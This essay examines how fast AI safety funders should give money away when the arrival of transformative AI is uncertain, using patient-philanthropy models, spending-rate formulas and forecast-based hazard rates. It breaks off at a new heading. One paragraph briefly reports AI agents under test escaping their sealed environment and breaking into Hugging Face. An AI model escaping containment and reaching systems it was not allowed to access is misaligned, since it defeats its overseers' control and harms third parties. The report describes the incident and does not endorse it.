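# How fast AI safety funders should spend when the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain

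## What is the choice between giving now and giving later, and why does AI make it harder?

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving meant to make advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe and more likely to benefit people. Its donors own much more than they give away in a year, so every year they choose how much to give and how much to leave invested.

Choosing between giving now and giving later would be an ordinary problem of charitable finance if anyone knew when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers expect it within a few years and others expect it to take decades. Early arrival is a reason to spend quickly, because some safety work has to be done before then, but it is also a reason to wait, because shares in AI companies may grow enormously in the meantime. Some donors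 and researchers would save most of the money for the period of fastest AI progress, while others would spend much of it beforehand.

### Who gives, and what the money buys

The largest AI safety funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 compilation based partly on guesswork, lists ten other funders, including a fund financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By its estimates, Coefficient Giving will give more in 2026 than those ten combined.

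Much of the money goes to research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to keep an AI system from doing damage even when its developers cannot trust it. Funders also pay for policy work and training. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects on safety standards for AI developers, law and international agreements, as well as training such as fellowships and mentorship for people who want to enter the field. A new project funded through that call would usually start with $200,000 to $2 million a year.

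Donors also pay for independent testing and investigation. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to find out what had happened. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Redwood could send him because philanthropists were already funding the laboratory, which is one reason to support such organisations before an emergency rather than only save money for one.

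### A funder with $100 million

A funder's spending rate is the share of its wealth that it gives away in a year. Its real return is what its investments earn in a year after inflation. A funder with $100 million and a real return of 5% can give everything away today, or invest it for ten years and then give about $163 million in today's dollars (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

The funder can also give some now and some later. If it gives 10% of what it holds at the start of each year, it gives away about $79 million over the decade and still has $57 million at the end. If it gives only what its investments earn, its wealth stays level, and if it gives less, its wealth grows. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, but find it hard because the fortune keeps growing.

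The best path depends on two more quantities. The first is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a funder counts later good for less than present good. A funder may discount later good because it prefers the present, or because it thinks a war or legal dispute unrelated to AI could end the project in any given year. At a discount rate of 2%, good done in ten years counts for about 82% as much as good done today.

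Diminishing returns mean that each further dollar in the same year does less good than the one before, since a sensible funder takes the best grants first. For illustration, suppose that the first $12.5 million given in a year does one unit of good, and that each doubling of the sum adds one unit more. With no discounting, the $100 million then works out like this:

| Plan | Given now | Given in ten years | Units of good |
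|---|---|---|---|
| Everything now | $100 million | nothing | 4.0 |
| Everything later | nothing | $163 million | 4.7 |
| Half now, half invested | $50 million | $81 million | 6.7 |

Giving the whole sum later beats giving it all today, but the extra $63 million adds less than one unit. A discount rate of 2% is enough to reverse the order, because it cuts the value of waiting from 4.7 to 3.9. With or without the discount, splitting the money does better still, because two moderate gifts in different years lose less to diminishing returns. A funder of this size therefore has to choose a schedule of spending rates over many years.

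### What the funder would have to know

The $163 million is only worth waiting for if it will still buy something useful, so the funder needs to estimate what the work will cost. If the price of safety research rises 5% a year faster than other prices, the whole gain disappears. The economist Tyler Cowen (2024) imagines the opposite case, in which AI halves the cost of fixing a problem within ten years. The $163 million would then buy as much as $326 million does today.

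Whether AI safety work will get cheaper or more expensive is unclear even in theory. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled safety spending and found reasons for costs to fall and reasons for them to rise. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for roughly what transformative AI means here.) Past research can make further progress cheaper by opening up separate problems that many people can work on at once. It can also make progress more expensive by leaving newcomers more to read before they can contribute. Cook and Corlouer think influence over AI companies and governments probably gets more expensive as more parties compete for it. Evidence does not settle the question either. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an essay in favour of waiting, acknowledges that it has no simple model or empirical finding on how the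 cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

The funder also has to ask whether the need will still exist. Cowen's point about falling costs leads him to focus on irreversible problems, since a cheaper remedy in ten years is no use if the damage is permanent. If other donors have paid for the best projects by then, the funder's money goes to weaker ones, an effect called crowding.

Finally, later donors know more. This is a standard argument for patient philanthropy, the practice of investing now in order to give more later, out of equal concern for future people. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, the economist Philip Trammell weighs the gains in money and knowledge against the risks of financial loss and of changes in society's values, and judges that waiting is still better. But some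 knowledge comes only from giving, and Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that a funder with no past grants has no results to learn from. Manifund is a platform for charitable grants, so it has an interest in faster giving, though the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

### Four ways AI enters the choice

Every long-lived foundation faces the uncertainties above. AI adds a possible end date, unusual investment returns, a change in what money can buy, and many new donors.

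The simplest difficulty is the end date, because some safety work helps only if people finish it before transformative AI arrives. For example, a test that catches a deceptive system is of little use after that system has taken control of something important. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of a good outcome depends on how much research and influence funders have built up by the year AGI arrives, and unspent money helps only if a warning comes early enough to spend it. In the $100 million example, if there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives within the ten years, and a gift after that date does no good, the $163 million is worth about $81 million in expectation, so giving now looks better.

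People disagree about whether such a date exists. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both of the research group Forethought, argue against treating AGI as a hard deadline in the group's July 2026 podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Manifund answers that humans may already have lost their influence by then. This disagreement is as much about politics and control as about money. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) describes a smaller deadline, American elections, where money that arrives after a campaign cannot affect what the candidates ran on.

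Investment returns, by contrast, favor giving later. MacAskill and Davidson think that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to multiply, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, and that markets have not yet priced this in. A tenfold gain would turn the $100 million into $1 billion, which would take about 47 years at 5%. A funder who believes this expects to give up many future dollars for each dollar given today. But AI shares would soar largely in worlds where transformative AI comes soon, so the funder may have little time to use the gains.

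The shares may also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, reports asking roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One of them passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. This is only a handful of opinions, but a fall of that size would leave a funder who had put the $100 million into such shares with $20 million.

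AI may also change what money can buy. Grantmakers now mostly need people, who are slow to find. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main thing limiting its work, and it thinks organisations get more from money today than from money in two years because they need time to hire and plan. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and managers, a funder could turn money into research almost at once, without the delay of hiring. This is a large part of Forethought's case for waiting. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy at a large scale may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour would shorten.

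Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, listed on the stock market in autumn 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about eleven times Forbes India's figure for Good Ventures, though the pledges cover all kinds of charity and AI safety will get only part. This new wealth weakens the high-return argument for waiting. If the patient funder's $100 million grows tenfold in AI stock, the new donors' stock does too, so the funder holds the same fraction of a larger total, or a smaller fraction once those donors start to give. Manifund makes this argument for giving early. It relies on the rough assumption that a funder's effect is proportional to its share of all giving, and it is weaker if the amount of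 useful work grows along with the money.

Coefficient Giving is speeding up partly because it expects this wave of donors and wants organisations in place that can use their money well. Relying on these donors also ties the budget for safety work to the share prices of AI companies. TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for checking AI systems just when the case for checking them grows stronger. One of Chen's respondents suggests that money would matter much less in that world. Both could be right, depending on why shares fall. If AI progress stalls, the danger is lower and funders have more time. But if a government shuts down one company and favours a rival, a possibility Chen raises, the donors' money could disappear while the danger remains.

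### The question in precise form

A funder that wants the arrival of transformative AI to go well must decide what share of its wealth to give away in each year, given its beliefs about when that arrival will happen. Its plan may include holding money back for the years after arrival. Existing answers differ widely. Manifund reports that MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might want to give 5% of its present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund would give 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, when Manifund replied, that is about 1.5% a year compared with 9% to 15%.

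The answer for a single funder differs from the answer for all funders together. Cook and Corlouer model one funder that controls all the money in the field. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate model but also treats all safety donors as a group. No real donor controls all the money. Suppose that funders together hold $1 billion, of which one funder owns $100 million, and that the best rate for the group is 10%, or $100 million this year. If the others give 3% of their $900 million, they supply $27 million, and the funder would have to give $73 million, nearly three quarters of its money, to close the gap. If the others give 12%, they supply $108 million, and the funder does better to keep its money invested.

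If one funder gives more this year, the others may also respond by holding back, so that total giving barely changes. The economist Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, treats this interaction as part of deciding when to spend whenever funders with different degrees of patience pay for the same thing. In the simplest cases of his later work, Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that patient funders give nothing early and impatient funders give nothing late. Impatient funders also gain by moving first, since they can spend on what they like and leave later spending to the others. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, perhaps partly because they are less affected by diminishing returns. A donor with $10,000 can put all of it into the best grant still open this year, and that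 grant will still have room for more funding.

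## What is the general case for investing now and giving later?

The general case for waiting starts from compound interest and does not depend on AI. The economist Robin Hanson made it before Philip Trammell turned it into a theory. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell recalls that most people who had written about the timing of gifts were thinking of global poverty and a wait of about ten years, whereas Hanson asked whether donors should save for centuries. Hanson's test was whether the interest rate is above zero or, more strictly, above the growth rate of the economy.

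The two versions of the test suit different kinds of giving. A fund earning a real return of 7% grows about 750,000-fold in 200 years, and that figure matters to a donor who wants to buy goods for people. If the fund outgrows the world economy by 2% a year, its share of the world's wealth rises only about 52-fold in that time. The smaller figure matters more to a donor who wants political influence, because rivals' money grows too.

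### Why other people's impatience helps a patient donor

*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018) explains why investment returns should usually exceed the rise in the cost of doing good. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which people discount their own later welfare simply because it is later. Suppose investors value $1 today the same as $1.07 next year. If they cared equally about both years, they would have to expect a given amount of welfare to cost 7% more next year. But if they discount next year's welfare by 2%, they expect its cost to rise by only about 5%. A donor who does not share their impatience can invest at 7%, give a year later and do about 2% more good. Over 35 years, those gains compound to double the good the money does.

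The cost of helping a particular group may rise faster than this for a while, for instance if very poor people are quickly getting richer. Trammell thinks it cannot do so forever, because the donor could always fall back on giving money to ordinary investors. In the interview he calculates that a donor with only that fallback would have to wait 279 years. By then, a fund growing 4.4% a year would be about 165,000 times larger, while people in rich countries, with incomes growing 2% a year, would be about 250 times richer. Giving them the fund would add more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest today. Trammell does not recommend this plan and uses it only to put a bound on the argument. The argument also assumes that extra money keeps adding to welfare however rich people become, and donors who give special weight to the worst off would reject it.

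Trammell argues that waiting cannot always do more good, so a donor should give eventually. He says investments must at some point stop outpacing the cost of doing good, because someone seizes the fund, good investments run out or the world is about to end.

This argument fails if investors are not really impatient. One reader of the 2018 essay pointed out that financial advisers ask clients about risk but not about impatience. Trammell conceded that this was the most likely flaw in his argument, since people may discount later payments only because they are unsure of getting them. He still thought the evidence favoured real impatience.

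*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that poor people who receive money today could put it into a global share fund themselves and earn the same 7%. If they would rather spend it, the paper argues, a donor who waits is overriding their judgement about their own lives. A patient donor can reply that today's recipients choose for themselves and perhaps for their children, but people born in a hundred years have no say.

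That reply depends on a moral view about time. Most moral philosophers hold that distance in time does not matter in itself, but Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that people have stronger duties to those who are closer to them in time. Donors also disagree. In a survey of people in effective altruism cited by Trammell, 44% of the 377 respondents did not discount for time at all, while 10% discounted by 5% a year or more.

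### The evidence from global poverty

The best numbers for the simple case come from cash gifts to very poor people. According to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, global shares returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years. Income at the 10th percentile of the world's population rose by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, a dollar does half as much good for someone whose income has doubled. The good an invested fund could do if given as cash to the poorest therefore grows by the difference between the two rates, about 2.5% a year, and doubles in about 28 years.

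The result is sensitive to η, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. The essay uses η = 1, but GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, sometimes uses η = 1.59 for a recipient's income. With the same growth figures, GiveWell's value cuts the gain from waiting to about 1% a year, and at an η of about 2 the gain disappears. When η is above 1, there is also a best year to give, which depends partly on how many people the donor can reach.

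Donors also have better options than giving cash, but those options may not last. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell argued that childhood vaccination was the most cost-effective charity of the 1960s and that donors have since funded nearly all of it that is practical. Trammell noted in 2020, as evidence on the other side, that GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through a charity it recommended had fallen from about $3,400 to about $2,000 because it had found a cheaper charity. A few years of one organisation's estimates cannot settle whether donors use up good opportunities faster than they find new ones over decades, and neither effect is much of a guide to the cost of AI safety research.

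### The best spending rate for one funder

Even a patient funder should give something now, because giving has diminishing returns. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the standard result to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and Trammell put it into the form that philanthropists use. That version assumes a single funder who pays for all the work on a cause, earns a steady real return r, discounts later good at a steady rate δ and plans for an unlimited future.

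If the funder gives x dollars in a year, one more dollar that year does good proportional to x^(−η). Doubling the year's spending halves the good that the next dollar does if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

A dollar invested for a year before it is given grows by r, but the funder discounts the good it does by δ. If r is above δ, the funder gains by moving money from this year to next. Each dollar moved makes a further dollar next year less useful, so the funder should stop when that fall in usefulness cancels r − δ. The usefulness of a further dollar falls η times as fast as spending rises, so on the best plan giving grows by (r − δ)/η each year.

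If the funder gives away a constant share of its wealth, its wealth grows at r minus that share, and its giving grows at the same pace. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the formula:

spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η

With r = 5%, it produces these rates:

| Discount rate δ | Spending rate at η = 1 | Spending rate at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

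At a discount rate of 0.5%, the funder with $100 million would give $500,000 in the first year if η = 1 and $2.75 million if η = 2. Annual giving would then grow by 4.5% a year if η = 1 and by 2.25% if η = 2, so after about 76 years it would be higher with η = 1.

A low δ means low spending because δ measures everything a funder loses by waiting in this model. When that loss is close to zero, diminishing returns are the only reason to give early. At η = 1 the investment return drops out of the formula. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the later funder richer and each later dollar less useful, and the two effects cancel. At η = 2 diminishing returns are steeper, so the funder does more to even out its giving between the poorer early years and the richer later ones. With η below 1 there may be no best plan. At η = 0.5 and r = 5%, for example, a funder with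 a discount rate of 2.5% or less can always improve its plan by waiting longer.

The choice of discount rate, δ, therefore matters a lot. Trammell very tentatively put the risk that a long-lived fund loses its money or its purpose at 0.5% a year. In the same interview, he estimated that effective altruism donors were giving away about 5% of their assets a year. At η = 1, that would be right only if the discount rate were 5%, which he thought was a somewhat high discount rate.

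The formula applies to all the money the funder expects to have, including future income. Suppose the funder with $100 million also expects gifts worth another $100 million in today's money. At a spending rate of 2.75%, it should give $5.5 million this year, or 5.5% of what it now holds. Trammell limits the η = 1 rule to times that are neither unusually good nor unusually bad for giving.

### When funders differ in patience

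A second funder changes the answer, because each can rely on the other to cover the spending in some years. Trammell models two funders who pay for the same thing, care only about the total spent on it, and differ only in their discount rates.

Suppose an impatient funder and a patient funder each have $50 million, r is 5% and η is 1. The impatient funder discounts at 5% and the patient one at 0.5%. If each were the only funder, the impatient one would give $2.5 million a year and the patient one would start at $250,000 a year. When both are giving, the patient funder thinks the early years already get too much money, so it adds nothing and lets its fortune grow. The impatient funder sees that the patient one will cover the distant years, so it stops saving for them and spends faster. As a result, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date, and the patient funder pays for everything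 afterwards.

Trammell's formulas give the date. It depends on whether both funders commit to their plans at once or the impatient one commits first:

| | Both commit at once | Impatient funder commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient funder's giving | $2.75 million a year | $3.1 million a year |
| Its money runs out after | 48 years | 32 years |
| Patient funder's wealth by then | $550 million | $253 million |
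| Patient funder's first yearly gift | $2.75 million | $1.3 million |

When both funders commit at the same time, total giving doesn't jump when one takes over from the other, since otherwise one of them would gain by moving money to the side with less giving. The impatient funder has an advantage if it commits first, because it can spend its money sooner, knowing that the patient funder will have to fill whatever gap it leaves. The patient funder then starts giving earlier, with less than half the wealth.

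Real funders rarely commit to a schedule. Instead, they watch one another and adjust. Trammell finds many possible outcomes here, but only one in which the funders always divide the years cleanly between them, and it matches the right-hand column. The impatient funder needs no formal promise, because it cannot get back money it has spent. The same pattern appears however small the difference in patience. Both funders could do better by agreeing on a shared schedule, with each ready to return to the clean division if the other broke the agreement. In his 2020 paper, Trammell also considers paying less patient partners to give later. He finds that a patient funder often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to do this. He concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

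The assumptions are strict. There are two funders and one cause, each funder knows the other's preferences and sees its spending, neither can use the money for anything else, and investments earn a safe, constant return. The impatient funder must also trust that the patient funder will give later. If it doubts this, or cares only about its own grants, it spends as it would alone and loses its first-mover advantage. In the example, the patient funder would still give nothing for about 44 years.

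Trammell also checks whether patient funders still give later than impatient ones when spending has lasting benefits, as with education or preventing human extinction. Under broad conditions, they do. This is surprising, since people usually associate preventing extinction with those who care most about the future. But the result concerns only the order in which the two funders give. If a dollar spent on preventing extinction now does enough more good than the larger sum it would grow into, both prefer to spend now.

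### Learning

Trammell wrote in 2018 that for most donors who share his broadly utilitarian outlook, the prospect of learning should outweigh everything else. He thought nobody could forecast the long-run effects of charity well, and that current attempts were about as likely to do harm as good. In the interview he also argues that most people now would rather a donor a thousand years ago had invested the money for a thoughtful philanthropist today, so we should expect later donors to think the same about us.

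Wiblin's co-host, Howie Lempel, doubted that past donors would have done so badly. In the 1950s, 60s or 70s, a donor with a global outlook might well have worked on preventing nuclear war or eliminating smallpox. Trammell agreed that there were arguments on both sides and that they were hard to quantify. Lempel also pointed out, in support of Trammell's view, that many people in effective altruism had moved from global health to long-term risks within about ten years, so they could easily change their minds again.

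Waiting produces knowledge only if somebody pays for the research. Trammell accepted in 2018 that funding it might be better than investing. He later added that if a question takes 20 years to answer and matters only for how a fund should spend its money in a hundred years, the fund can start the research in year 80, with far more money. Research that might change the decision about when to give cannot wait. Trammell's own work is of this kind, though he admitted he had not calculated whether it was a better use of money than investing.

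### Is the present unusually influential?

The main objection to waiting is that we may be living at a time that offers far more influence over the future than most others. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at "the hinge of history", because what happens in the next few centuries will determine whether humanity survives its own technology.

Will MacAskill challenged this idea in his September 2019 essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* As Wiblin summarises it, humanity might last for another million centuries, so before looking at any evidence one should give this century about a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. Only extraordinary evidence could overcome such a low starting probability. People also tend to think their own time is special, because they can see what is at stake now but not what will be at stake in the distant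 future. On this reasoning, one might raise the chance to one in a thousand or even one in a hundred, but one could never be confident that this century is the most influential.

Several readers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, replied that the starting odds should be much higher for early centuries. Early centuries can shape later ones, and a catastrophe in one would leave later ones with no influence at all. Wiblin came away thinking that the starting odds might be about 1%, and that the evidence could raise them to 10%.

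Trammell thinks a donor can decide when to spend without settling whether this century is the most influential ever. A fund may be stolen or stray from its purpose, so it cannot count on reaching the distant future. Spending now therefore requires this century to be the most influential of only about the next ten, which is much easier to believe. It also requires this particular year or decade to stand out. If the next 400 years are all equally important, a donor should still invest and spend in year 350, with vastly more money. Trammell applied this standard to the Covid-19 pandemic and judged that patient donors should probably hold back, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors would gladly pay to reduce it.

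Trammell also expects interest rates to reflect some of the urgency. If everyone knew of a 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors would demand a return about one percentage point higher, so saving would pay better too. But a donor who sees a danger that investors have missed gets no extra return for waiting. Interest rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis, which Trammell attributes to people not knowing how great the risk was.

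MacAskill's view has since changed a lot. He now thinks donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, largely because of what AI labour could let them buy. He still favours saving, but for a period that may be years away rather than centuries. This fits Trammell's distinction, since donors living in an important era still have reason to save if a more important moment lies ahead.

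In 2020, Trammell had already made an exception for AI. He agreed that if transformative AI is coming within about ten years, donors should not miss an important and fleeting chance to spend. If it is further off, he thought the choice between spending and waiting becomes unclear again.

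## How does a possible arrival date change the best spending rate?

Trammell's exception for AI can be added to his formula with one more number, the hazard rate λ. This is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. For now, we assume that a funder's money can do no good after it arrives.

### Arrival as a yearly risk

If λ is 10%, a gift that the funder puts off for a year has a 90% chance of still mattering. If the funder puts it off for ten years, the chance is about 35% (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Each year of waiting therefore costs the funder δ, because it discounts later good, and also λ, because AI may arrive first. The two losses add up, so δ + λ takes the place of δ:

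spending rate = r − (r − δ − λ)/η

At η = 1, the investment return again has no effect, and the best spending rate rises from δ to δ + λ. A funder with $100 million and a discount rate of 1% would give $1 million in the first year if it ignored AI, and $11 million if it accounted for a λ of 10%. Steeper diminishing returns reduce this effect because they make it less effective to concentrate gifts in a few years. At η = 2 and a 5% return, the same 10% hazard raises the best rate from 3% to 8%.

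In hindsight, a funder that follows this plan will often seem to have spent too slowly. If it gives 11% a year and earns 5%, its wealth shrinks by about 6% a year. There is an even chance that AI arrives within seven years, leaving the funder with about $66 million or more that it can no longer use. But there is about a one-in-seven chance that arrival takes more than twenty years, and the funder needs money for that case too.

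Economists have long studied how to plan for an event whose date is unknown. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied people who do not know when they will die. Such a person multiplies the welfare of each future year by the chance of being alive to enjoy it, so the risk of death works like extra impatience. Dasgupta and Heal (1974) asked how fast a country should use up a resource such as oil if someone may invent a substitute at an unknown date. If the invention makes the remaining oil worthless, its possible arrival works like a higher discount rate. An AI safety funder is more like the country with oil, since the funder survives but its remaining money loses its value.

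The comparison with mortality fails in one respect, because nobody sells AI safety funders the equivalent of an annuity. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, people can buy annuities at a fair price, giving up money they would have left at death in exchange for more while they live. A similar contract for funders would take their money if AI arrived and pay them extra for every year it did not.

### What the forecasts imply

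Forecasters usually publish a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. If the hazard never changes, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−λt). That chance falls to one half when

λ = ln 2 / years to the median

where ln 2 is about 0.693. A median six years away gives a hazard of about 11.6% a year, and a median 24 years away gives about 2.9%.

Both figures correspond to real forecasts. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, about six years away. To count, one system must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to catch it out, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

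The 24-year figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which a panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the experts were forecasting a harder event, AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, which lowers the hazard from 2.9% to about 2.1%.

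The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects transformative AI much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. With nearly fourteen months left, that implies a hazard of 38% to 92% a year. At rates this high, the hazard λ is larger than the probability of arrival within a year. For example, a hazard of 92% a year leaves a 40% chance that such AI has not arrived after a year.

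These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a funder who thinks a slowdown is possible should use a lower hazard. They also rest heavily on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and Lifland and his co-authors attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi accepts much of the alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat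 below 50%.

A forecast can depend as much on how the question defines transformative AI as on who answers it. In a survey of AI researchers that Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while the median date for automating every occupation was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the two dates are so far apart. They collected the answers in December 2024, so neither forecast accounts for the past two years of progress.

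With a discount rate of 1% and η = 1, and counting from late 2026, the forecasts give these rates:

| Event | Forecast | Hazard λ | Best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every occupation | median 2098 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| AGI, expert panel | median 2050 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | median 2042 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| One AI system passes the Metaculus tests | median October 2032 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
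| AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% | 39–93% |

A funder needs to forecast when its grants will stop making a difference, and none of these events quite marks that moment. Zvi lists several milestones that people conflate under the word "timelines", including a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point might come years after AI passes a set of tests, though for some kinds of work, such as shaping the first laws on AI, it might come before.

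The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. After the METR report, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If the hazard rate λ is constant, moving the median from four years away to one year away raises λ from 17% to 69% a year. A foundation that recalculated its budget after each update would switch between very different plans. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of experts, finds that no group's forecasts look especially reliable.

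### Why the median is not enough

A constant hazard is convenient, but nobody has a strong reason to believe in it. Fortunately the η = 1 case has a simple rule that works for any set of beliefs about dates. Each future year deserves money in proportion to its weight, which is the chance that AI has not yet arrived, reduced by the discount rate. This year has a weight of one. Adding up the weights of all years gives the number of useful years the funder can expect, so this year's share of the money is

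spending rate = 1 / expected useful years

With a constant hazard the expected number of useful years is 1/(δ + λ), which gives the earlier formula again.

Suppose instead that the funder does not discount and knows AI will arrive in exactly T years. The funder then has T useful years, so its first-year spending rate is about 1/T. With ten years left, it gives a tenth of its money this year, a ninth of what remains next year, and so on until it gives everything in the last year. If it starts with $100 million and earns 5%, its yearly gifts rise from $10 million in the first year to $15.5 million in the last.

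This deadline comes earlier for grants that take time to work. If a training programme needs two years to produce researchers, the last useful gift comes two years earlier, and the best rate for the first year rises from 10% to 12.5%. Under a constant hazard, a two-year delay cuts the expected value of every gift by the same proportion, so the best rate doesn't change.

The hazard could also rise and then fall. Human mortality only rises with age: in a standard curve that Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, uses, the yearly risk of death is 0.8% at 65 and reaches about 32% at 100. For AI, a funder may think that arrival is unlikely in the next couple of years, much more likely while companies are rapidly increasing investment and AI is speeding up its own development, and less likely again if all that effort fails to produce it. The table compares three beliefs that share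 a median of six years, at a discount rate of 1%:

| Belief about arrival | Expected useful years | Best rate this year |
|---|---|---|
| It will come in exactly six years | 5.8 | 17.2% |
| The hazard is 11.6% every year | 8.0 | 12.6% |
| The hazard is 2% for three years, 21% for the next five and 3% afterwards | 13.2 | 7.5% |

For a funder with the third belief, the best plan is to give 7.5% now, raise the rate to 8.8% when the dangerous years begin, and lower it to 4% by their end. Using the formula δ + λ with the current hazard would be a mistake, because it would mean giving 3% now and 22% when those years begin. The best rate is higher than the formula's now because the funder can see the dangerous years coming and wants to act before them. It is lower when they begin because there is about a 35% chance that AI still won't have arrived when they end, and the funder would then need money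 for a long quieter period. Zvi makes a similar point without the mathematics, arguing that a plan that depends on having time after 2027 is bad, but so is one that fails if nothing decisive happens that year.

Real forecasts have long tails too. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives a 25% chance of arrival by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041. The implied hazard is about 12.5% a year until the first date, then 9% until the second and 7% until the third. After that it drops below 2%, since forecasters gave a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199.

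The best rate would be 11% using only the median from that copy, but it is about 6.5% using the whole spread and assuming a constant hazard between the dates. Almost half of the expected useful years lie after 2041, even though general AI takes that long to arrive in only a quarter of cases. A funder who thinks the forecasters gave very late dates more probability than they really believed has less reason to trust the 6.5%. The spread also shifted within months: by the end of October 2025, the first-quartile date had moved later, to October 2028, according to a related Metaculus page by Anthony (2020). That change lowers the near-term hazard from 12.5% to just under 10%.

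The same rule applies when forecasters disagree. Suppose a funder thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 38%, the low end of the AI Futures range, or 2.9%, from the expert panel's median. The funder should average the expected useful years, 2.6 and 25.7, which gives about 14 years and a best spending rate of 7.1%. Averaging the two best rates instead would give about 21%, which would leave too little for the slow case, where there are many years to fund.

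The fast forecast becomes less believable as time passes without arrival. After two years without arrival, the funder should think it only about one-third likely, and the funder's best spending rate falls to 5.5%. A hazard can fall even if nothing about AI has changed, and one reason is that the funder is learning which forecast is more likely to be right.

### When money keeps some value after arrival

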